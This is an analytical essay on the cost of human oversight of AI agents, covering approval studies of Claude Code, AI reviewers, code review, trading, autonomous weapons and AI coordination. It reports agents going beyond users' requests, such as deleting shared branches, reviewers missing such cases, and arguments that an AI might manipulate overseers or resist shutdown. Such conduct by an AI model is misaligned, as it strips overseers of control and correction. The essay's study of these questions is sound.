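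Those percentages don't show that users were careless. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a more informative controlled experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an AI reviewer caught 89%. The testers' rate was low even before fatigue set in, and it fell from about 17% to 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

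Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and a paid tester has less to lose than someone working on her own files. Anthropic also examined real sessions that had been flagged. Help Net Security reports that manual approval was more than twice as likely as AI review to end in a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But Anthropic didn't assign users to a method, so the two groups may have given Claude different work.

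Many experienced users had stopped approving individual actions by choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. Among people with 750 sessions, this was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

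Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving actions to monitoring them. That seems plausible, although experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user at the screen can often follow it. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, run longer than most people will watch a screen. By January 2026 they lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

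In a sample of other agents built on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Anthropic concluded that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The company would benefit from that policy, but its testers' results support the claim about safety, at least for the kind of approval most users give.

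### When code arrives faster than people can read it

People who check finished work are under less pressure than those who approve each command, but they can also fall behind. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

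By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI system reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%.

The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number with a written comment still rose by roughly two thirds, about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout and handled the extra work by approving more without comment. This suggests that each person's capacity for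 careful review barely changed.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and bug fixes didn't become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and didn't limit its developers' use of the tools.

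A company that competed with this one but kept human review at the old rate of 89% would have needed more reviewers or faced longer queues. AI-written pull requests already took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, after allowing for their author, size and month.

Review has declined similarly in open-source projects among the people who rely most on automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request at 224 organisations with AI projects. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, though this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early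 2024 to below 30%. Coding agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so part of the difference between these contributors and everyone else isn't due to AI.

Most developers haven't handed code review over to AI completely. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), between 39% and 46%, depending on the kind of use, had AI write review comments that a person then checked or edited, while 13% to 23% let AI produce them autonomously. More developers, 79%, used AI to understand a change. That may let a reviewer handle more changes while still making the decision herself.

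### Trading faster than people can react

Automated trading is already too fast for a person to approve each action. Suppose a program decides in a millisecond and only 1% of its trades need approval. Even if a trader answered every request in one second, the program would take 11 times as long on average, and most of the opportunities would be gone.

In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because a fast trading firm can't involve many people in its decisions, and the few it does involve may struggle to work out what is wrong before the losses mount. Someone has to notice the fault, find the program responsible and be confident that stopping it won't make matters worse, which can take much longer than pressing the button to stop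 it.

Stock exchanges have a slower form of oversight for the market as a whole. In the United States, all trading normally halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close. Software can detect the fall at once, and the halt then gives people time to think.

The halt applies to every firm, so no firm falls behind by stopping. If one firm paused its own programs for 15 minutes, its rivals would keep trading. But a halt stops only the problems that set off its trigger, and the market fell nowhere near 7% when Knight lost its money. A halt also requires an exchange that can stop everyone from trading at once. No equivalent body can stop all purchasing agents, or all weapons that react faster than people.

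### Asking less often

Human approval can cause less delay if people approve whole plans instead of individual steps. Suppose the head buyer spends ten minutes reviewing a plan that takes the agent 10,000 steps. At one second per step, the job takes 6% longer than it would without her review. At 0.1 seconds per step, it takes 60% longer, so she would need to approve larger plans as the agent got faster to keep the percentage from rising.

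Approving an agent's plan gives a person meaningful control if the plan includes the decisions she would care about and the agent has to stop before departing from it. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project). The agent issued a command to delete copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Similarly, someone who approves a plan to "reduce the cost of parts" has left the agent to decide almost everything.

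People could instead approve only irreversible actions. In a February study, Anthropic classified 0.8% of agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. If each of these waited a minute for approval, an agent that took ten seconds per step would need about 5% longer. An agent that took one second per step would need 48% longer, and one that took 0.1 seconds would need 5.8 times as long. This is a good solution for today's slower agents, but approval would still slow faster ones substantially.

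It also relies on someone recognising which actions can't be undone. The factory could restore a weakened inspection at any time, but customers would already have bought bicycles with bad saddles. If requests were rarer, the head buyer would have more time for each, but the testers did poorly even on their first requests, which suggests that she would also need to understand what she was approving.

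AI review goes further because it can keep the slowdown from growing as agents get faster. A person's response time stays roughly the same, while an AI reviewer can speed up along with the agents, so h/s needn't rise.

Anthropic's reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, then reasons at length only about actions it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. On 10,000 real actions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic reported, particularly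 because file edits escaped review.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Users should be better at judging consent, since they know what they meant. Anthropic returns the decision to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and it doesn't consider the reviewer a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

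People still oversee a system that relies on an AI reviewer if they write the reviewer's rules and apply Christiano's counterfactual oversight to its decisions. This oversight becomes a formality if nobody looks at the sampled decisions, or if the agent and its reviewer make the same mistakes and people see only what the reviewer flags. Late in He and colleagues' study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The researchers advise companies to decide beforehand which changes can skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read.

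## Warfare

Of the areas on Dai's list, warfare is the one where a delay most obviously decides the contest. A factory may pay too much for saddles if it waits an hour for the head buyer's approval, but a warship that waits that long for permission to shoot at an incoming missile will be hit. Armed forces already use weapons that fire without waiting for human permission.

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones aren't autonomous weapons, because a pilot chooses the target. Some autonomous weapons use no AI. An autonomous weapon also isn't necessarily the kind of fully autonomous system Dai had in mind, because the people who launch it have usually chosen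 the enemy, the area and the type of target, and they can decide not to launch another.

Armed forces let software make the final decision mainly because there is no time to ask a person, the enemy has jammed the radio link, or there are too few people to control all the vehicles.

### Too little time

If a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at a kilometre a second, the crew has 30 seconds to stop it. An officer who takes five seconds to check each target can approve fire against six missiles. If twenty arrive together, she cannot approve fire against the other fourteen in time. This is why many air defences have automatic modes. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, counted at least 30 countries with such defences in *Army of None* (2018).

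In a missile defence system's automatic mode, software decides whether a fast object is a missile and when to fire at it. Officers can still decide hours earlier whether to switch the mode on and which part of the sky it covers. The argument that humans react too slowly also doesn't apply to escalation. A government whose defences have just shot down twenty missiles can take a day to choose between a diplomatic protest and a bombing raid.

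Close air combat is another case where fractions of a second matter. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest of simulated dogfights in which a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. But the program always knew exactly where its opponent was, and it relied on head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid pilots to practise. In 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force tested AI pilots in a modified F-16 against an F-16 flown by a human. Safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights, but DARPA didn't publish the score. These tests show that software can fly a close fight, but they provide little evidence of how it would do in longer-range combat, where finding and identifying the enemy matters more than quick turns.

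Cyberattacks can be faster still. In 2003, the Slammer worm initially doubled the number of computers it had infected every 8.5 seconds, and it reached about 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Defenders who had to approve each blocked connection could not have kept up. But Slammer was a tiny program that made no real decisions. It spread quickly because it copied itself without waiting for approval, and defenders can match that speed by approving a blocking rule beforehand.

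Some writers expect the same pressure to reach military headquarters. In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) predict that AI agents will produce war plans in seconds, while Western armed forces now take 24 to 72 hours to reach a decision. They think whoever adopts such agents first will have a decisive advantage. They support the prediction with imagined scenarios rather than measurements, and they acknowledge that two of them are executives at Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon. They would still keep people in charge. Agents would revise plans overnight, with people monitoring them, and present recommendations in the morning.

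How much human approval would slow an army depends on how long its decisions take to carry out. Suppose agents draft a plan in a minute and a general takes an hour to approve it. A rival that skips the approval decides about 60 times as fast. But if ships and troops then need 24 hours to get into position, the whole operation takes about 25 hours instead of 24, or roughly 4% longer.

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new doctrine envisages AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select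 or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so this doesn't contradict the doctrine's warning about future war.

### Jammed links and too few pilots

The war in Ukraine provides the best-known evidence on jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone using video from its camera, and a jammer near the target can cut the link in the last few hundred metres. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation of this kind raised hit rates from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

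On average, a unit uses nearly seven drones for each hit at a hit rate of 15%, and about 1.3 at 75%. That would be a large advantage, but the figures aren't from a controlled trial. Hit rates also depend on the target, the weather, the pilot and the amount of jamming, so the software may not account for the whole difference. Suppliers of guidance equipment have included the Ukrainian companies The Fourth Law and NORDA Dynamics. Auterion, an American-German company, announced in July 2025 that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract.

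The pilot still chooses the target in these strikes, so most of the reported gain didn't require people to give up that choice. Some units avoid jamming without autonomy by flying drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The pilot stays in control until impact, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy when a weapon must search for hours out of contact, because its operator can't choose a particular target before the link fails.

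The shortage of operators affects large groups of drones, boats or ground vehicles. If a thousand drones each need a pilot throughout a 30-minute flight, they require a thousand pilots. If each needs a person for only one minute, 34 pilots could be enough, provided the drones take turns. In a mass attack, they are more likely to need attention at the same moment. A commander could still choose one target area for the whole group and let software divide up the work. She would then control the timing and purpose of the attack, but not which drone hits which target.

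Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* cites Reuters reporting that weapons with autonomous capabilities had raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East by November 2026. A News cautions that public information often doesn't show how involved people were in a particular attack. Nobody outside the armed forces can therefore reliably say how many targets software has chosen.

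The United States is preparing to use far more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the command is still a concept, while the Army has orders to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles and artillery, among other systems, for use by the 2028 financial year. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two months after Hegseth proposed the command, the project's leaders issued a memo with near-term deadlines for making the plan more concrete. These plans show that the Pentagon expects autonomy to be valuable, but they don't establish how much of that autonomy requires reducing human control.

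### Deciding in advance

An air-defence officer can authorise her battery to fire for the next two hours at anything that enters a certain block of sky, flies like a missile and doesn't transmit a friendly identification code. Like a purchasing agent allowed to spend up to 5,000 euros without asking, the battery needs no further approval within those limits, so it reacts as fast as one with no overseer.

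The officer loses something only when a worthwhile target falls outside the limits, or when circumstances change and the limits no longer fit. She can set wider limits to include more targets, but that makes a change in circumstances more dangerous. A two-hour permission is fairly safe over an empty stretch of sea, but over an airport, hundreds of people could die if the enemy's missiles and a crowded airliner arrived together.

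The main American rule on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon's controls must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do, and let trained operators switch functions on and off.

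The weapon must also complete each attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it has to break off or get further instructions before continuing. This requirement could put an American weapon at a disadvantage in combat. A jammed drone that has reached its time limit can't receive new instructions, so it has to break off, while a rival without that restriction can keep searching.

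Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. A later version needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures go beyond what the officials approved. These reviews don't cause delays in battle, but they could slow developers who need to respond quickly to an enemy's new tactics.

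The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. These weapons may defend manned bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed uncrewed ones, against sudden or massed attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain non-lethal weapons are also exempt. The policy therefore allows autonomy most clearly where there is the least time to react. It doesn't apply to cyber operations.

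The directive requires an "appropriate" level of human judgement, and the Arms Control Association objects that the 2023 revision again left that phrase undefined. The phrase hadn't changed since the first version, and according to CNAS (2023), a defence think tank, it has been central to the American position in UN discussions. People often read more into the directive than it contains. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), for example, describes it as requiring human involvement in every operational engagement of an AI-based system.

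In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive again and told it to review the text every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risk of a hasty update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, saw disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means as a more basic problem.

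Authorisation in advance depends on good testing and monitoring. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. An officer relying on one of these systems might reasonably want more assurance, although some projects were at an early stage and ten can't represent all 300.

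### The attempt to limit every side

A treaty that banned the same autonomous weapons for every country would work like a trading halt on a stock exchange. If every country obeyed it, none would fall behind the others. Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

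The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, but they did not issue a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

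Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the proposal. The existing laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But for at least the next two years, a country that requires more human control than its enemies do can't rely on this convention to hold them to the same standard.

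### How autonomy can lose a war

A faster weapon is worse than a slower one if it fires at the wrong target. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The following month, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In Scharre's account, the Patriot system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

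In the Tornado case, soldiers had a chance to stop the launch, but they trusted the computer. The deaths are therefore evidence against both automatic fire and approval by a hurried person who accepts whatever is on the screen. Annett and Giordano describe a more general form of this problem, in which AI ranks and filters what officers see, and officers may keep the authority to decide while the system largely determines the decision. If the same system also assesses the damage afterwards, its mistakes can reinforce one another.

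Such errors are hard to avoid because there are so many friendly aircraft. With 10,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles, a system that detects every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile will raise 20 alarms, half of them false. If it fires at all of them, it destroys 10 friendly aircraft to stop 10 missiles. A person who can recognise half of the false alarms without missing any real ones would save five aircraft, but only if she has time to check the alarms.

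An enemy can also study software and exploit its weaknesses. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which US Marines tried to approach a detection system trained to recognise people. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a small tree. The system didn't detect any of them, though a human guard would have noticed a moving box. Go programs that play far better than any person have similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that was poor at ordinary Go but won over 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest programs, by inducing a particular kind of mistake.

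These failures hurt an army more when thousands of weapons run the same software, since a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them. Human soldiers make more varied mistakes and can warn each other about a new trick the same day. An army whose weapons are under human oversight could also recover if people reviewed failed attacks and changed the software quickly. A fully autonomous system might learn even faster if it detected that it was being fooled.

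Unintended escalation could do even more harm. Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which two countries' weapons respond to each other before anyone can intervene, as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on these weapons at the Pentagon, argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that fear of losing a war fought at machine speed could make governments act hastily in a crisis.

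The evidence that the speed of autonomous systems can cause unintended escalation comes mostly from games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a wargame in which this happened. A single game with invented weapons can show how such escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

More recent studies test language models on political decisions, where the need for fast reactions is not a reason to hand over control. Jensen, one of the three writers on agentic warfare, and other researchers tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). Some models recommended escalation significantly more often than others, so how readily a country escalates could depend partly on which company's model it uses.

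For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender. One model was cautious in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. The models played each other with no human lives at stake, so the games don't show that people would have done better or that a government's own system would behave the same way. But the results give governments good reason to leave such decisions to people, who usually have hours or days to make them.

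Escalation doesn't necessarily favour the more careful side. If a country's autonomous weapons start a nuclear war by mistake, the war may destroy both that country and a neighbour that kept its weapons under close control.

### The overseer as a target

An enemy can also attack the people whom overseen systems serve, a weakness that faster reactions can't remove. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) lists ways people might fail to match an unaligned AI's strategy even with equal resources. The fourth is that an enemy could kill or threaten the people, and the fifth is that it could persuade them to act against their own interests.

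An AI that cares only about making paperclips loses nothing it values if every human dies. It can therefore threaten to release a plague, and an AI that serves people can't make an equivalent threat. A shelter might keep a few thousand people alive, including the overseers, but the first AI could still threaten the billions outside.

Christiano cautions that machines also depend on fragile infrastructure. AI systems need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people still run most of the industries that supply them. An AI that killed everyone today probably couldn't keep its computers running for long. People would lose this protection if robots took over the mines, factories and power stations. In his earlier exchange with Dai, Christiano expected people's physical fragility to matter only until people could run as software, but nobody knows whether or when that will be possible.

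In the discussion below the 2019 post, Dai pointed out that some people want to end all life, for example to prevent suffering, and might build an AI to do it. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage. He was less worried about recklessness, because he thought it much easier to cause human extinction on purpose than by accident.

Persuasion may not require weapons. An enemy that can't penetrate an air-defence network could convince the minister in charge that the missiles on her screen are a false alarm, or promise to spare her family if she switches the network off. A fully autonomous system has no minister to deceive or bribe, although an enemy might still fool its sensors or break into its software.

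Dai argued that an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands their goals and pursues them directly, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that he meant an AI should serve its user's preferences as they would be on reflection, including her wish to be well informed and to remain in control, rather than follow her opinion at each moment. The AI can't simply ask her whether she is in control, because she may not be able to tell. On this view, an order she gave only because the enemy had tricked her might not be what she really wanted.

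Dai saw that this could make the AI harder to correct. If it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, it would resist her attempts to shut it down. Suppose the minister orders a ceasefire after a long conversation with the enemy's AI. If her system obeys, the enemy can win by persuading her. If it refuses because it thinks the enemy has manipulated her, she can no longer stop the war, even if she has simply changed her mind.

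Christiano thought it might be wise to make AI systems accept correction in every case, even when their users wouldn't want this on reflection. People would then have to protect themselves against persuasion in other ways. A government could require two officials to confirm any order to stand down, or have software screen what the enemy sends them. A ten-minute delay for such checks would make little difference to a ceasefire, but would be far too long for a crew deciding whether to switch off an automatic defence about to fire on a friendly aircraft.

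## Coordination with other AI systems

A system that always lets its users stop or redirect it may have trouble making promises that other AI systems believe, because its users could make it break those promises. Dai included cooperation and coordination in his list of crucial areas and had been writing about how AIs might cooperate since at least 2008.

### Merging instead of trading

Two companies can work together by trading or merging. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to manage more people who have their own interests. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that AIs could merge without that continuing difficulty. Two AIs would build a third that maximises a weighted average of their *utility functions*, the numerical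 scores that each gives to possible outcomes, and then transfer everything they own to it. Each would need to check only once, during construction, that the successor had the agreed goal.

Suppose systems A and B are equally strong and both want the same 100 units of material. Each values an outcome at the square root of the number of units it receives, so extra units matter less and less. A war would destroy 36 units and give the winner the other 64. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × √64 = 4 to each system. A successor that weights them equally would choose A's share, x, to maximise

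0.5 × √x + 0.5 × √(100 − x).

The best choice is 50 units each, worth about 7.1 to each system. If building and checking the successor used up 68 units, each system would get 16 units, worth 4, and fighting would be just as good.

A treaty to divide the material equally would be worth as much as a merger if both sides kept it. But A might use the peace to prepare an attack, so B would have to keep watching A and arming against it. After a complete merger, neither side would have anything left to attack with. Dai thought any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one for this reason.

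Choosing the successor's goal can be difficult, however. If A and B valued each unit equally, a successor with equal weights wouldn't care how it divided the material, and one with slightly unequal weights would give everything to one side. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gave two more cases where a weighted average fails. In one, an AI succeeds only if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another only if at least 60% becomes staples. Their successor would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. (They could get around this by tossing a coin they both trusted and building a successor with the winner's goal.)

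The other case involves different beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and an attempt costs a dollar, which each values at 2. Acting separately, each would try its own combination, expecting 2.7 from the attempt. If they merged into a successor that averaged their beliefs, it would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from an attempt, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

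### Why other systems might avoid an overseen one

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that a safety method can't keep an AI competitive unless it preserves the AI's ability to coordinate with others. His example was a *corrigible* AI, one that lets people shut it down or change how it works. It seemed to him that such an AI couldn't merge with one that wasn't corrigible, or was corrigible in a different way.

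An act-based purchasing agent could contribute little to the weighted average, because nobody has written down everything the head buyer would approve of. It could supply its best model of her judgement, but that model might be wrong as soon as she changed her mind. If the successor kept consulting her, the other AI would be giving its resources to a system that she could redirect. If the successor stopped consulting her, she would lose the power to correct it that oversight was meant to give her.

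A deal may still be possible. Suppose A answers to a person who, with probability q, will take over the successor and keep all 100 units. Merging is then worth (1 − q) × 7.1 to B, which is better than a war if q is below about 43%. But if a fully autonomous system offered B the same terms without that risk, B would do better to merge with that system. So A's corrigibility might hurt it mainly by making it a less attractive partner.

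Overseers could also lower the risk to B. They might put only part of their resources into the successor, or have both AIs answer to one committee so that both were corrigible in the same way. But the committee's members would then have to agree with each other, which would bring back the difficulty of human coordination.

Coordination is much easier among systems that serve the same person. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, written later in 2019, Dai considers a company whose workers are all AIs aligned with its chief executive. Companies usually stop growing when the cost of coordinating more people outweighs the savings from size. This company would avoid nearly all the costs that come from differences in values, such as office politics and monitoring people who might shirk. Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under copies of one AI to get the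 same benefit, and outcompete countries that refused.

A thousand purchasing agents could therefore work together well for one head buyer, but if they worked for a thousand factories, they would have the same conflicts as the factories. Even copies with a common purpose can be hard to train as a team. *AGIs as collectives* points out that one member's clumsy attempts at a new skill can disrupt the others' work. The resulting drop in reward trains that member to stop trying. An autonomous group trained on shared results would have this problem too.

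### If unaligned systems form a coalition

In 2019, Christiano listed ways that people might fail to match unaligned AIs. The ninth was that the AIs might form one efficient coalition while people could not. He thought people's losses would be bounded, and simple arithmetic supports this if the coalition gains only by avoiding waste.

Suppose five unaligned systems and five groups of people each control 10 units of resources. The systems merge and waste nothing. The groups of people keep competing with each other and waste 20% of what they have on lawyers, spies and weapons. The systems still have 50 units and people have 40, so people's share falls from 50% to about 44%. This loss is serious, but it is limited to what people could have saved by cooperating.

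They could lose much more if the waste recurred every year, or if the coalition used its unity to take their resources. European governments competed fiercely in the 1880s, yet they met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, without inviting any African rulers. The Europeans also had better weapons, so their coordination explains only part of their conquest of Africa.

The economist Robin Hanson hoped that law would protect people in a world of far more capable machines. If the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property, people could live comfortably on what they owned. Dai objected that AIs which could merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves, let alone the laws that protected human property. Hanson's hope is more plausible if merging is difficult, which depends partly on whether AIs can check each other's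 intentions.

### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied an extreme case, in which each side can read the other's source code. They often use the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Whatever the other player does, a player scores 1 more by defecting, so two self-interested players both defect and get 0.

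In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz asked what would happen if the players submitted programs that could read each other before choosing. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution, a program that cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this kind of stable pair a *program equilibrium*.

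A single extra space would make Tennenholtz's program treat a friendly opponent as an enemy, so Oesterheld looked for something more robust. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends when one of them cooperates outright. With ε at 1%, that takes about 100 levels on average. The method works even when the opponent's code is hard to interpret. With three players, though, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially, and a coalition of many systems would need a better method.

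Another program cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a fixed length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If its logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. Two copies of the program cooperate with each other if the limit is large enough. Let S be the statement that they cooperate. If S has a short enough proof, each copy finds it and cooperates, which makes S true. The logician Martin Löb proved, roughly, that a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So the proof exists, and both copies find it.

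Letting programs read each other's code doesn't determine how the players divide the gains from cooperation. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any feasible result that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. In the game above, one program might always cooperate while the other defected half the time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. Both players do better than under mutual defection, so this uneven split can also be an equilibrium, and the players would still have to bargain over which equilibrium to choose.

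An overseen system's behaviour is harder to predict from its code if that code includes a step such as "ask the head buyer". A program that needs proof that the other system will cooperate would probably find none and defect. The head buyer could avoid this for small deals by authorising them in advance, since code that honours every order under 5,000 euros is as easy to check as an autonomous system's code. She might later replace that code, but an autonomous system might also rewrite its own after the inspection.

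In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs with only partial information about each other. They proved that if each player can always swap in a program that behaves differently but looks the same to its opponent, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both sides defect. Testing a potential partner has the same weakness if the partner can tell tests from real dealings.

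They also ran simulations with eight simple programs, in which programs that earned more became more common over time. They varied how sure a program had to be before it cooperated. They also varied transparency, which is the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removed. When programs had to be 80% sure, every stable outcome at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that had to be only 50% sure could cooperate at a transparency of 0.14, while those that had to be certain required complete transparency.

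A little more information can therefore make a large difference, but the exact thresholds mean little outside these eight programs. The sharp cut-off also relies on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the alternative assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

### Whether advanced systems will have goals that others can check

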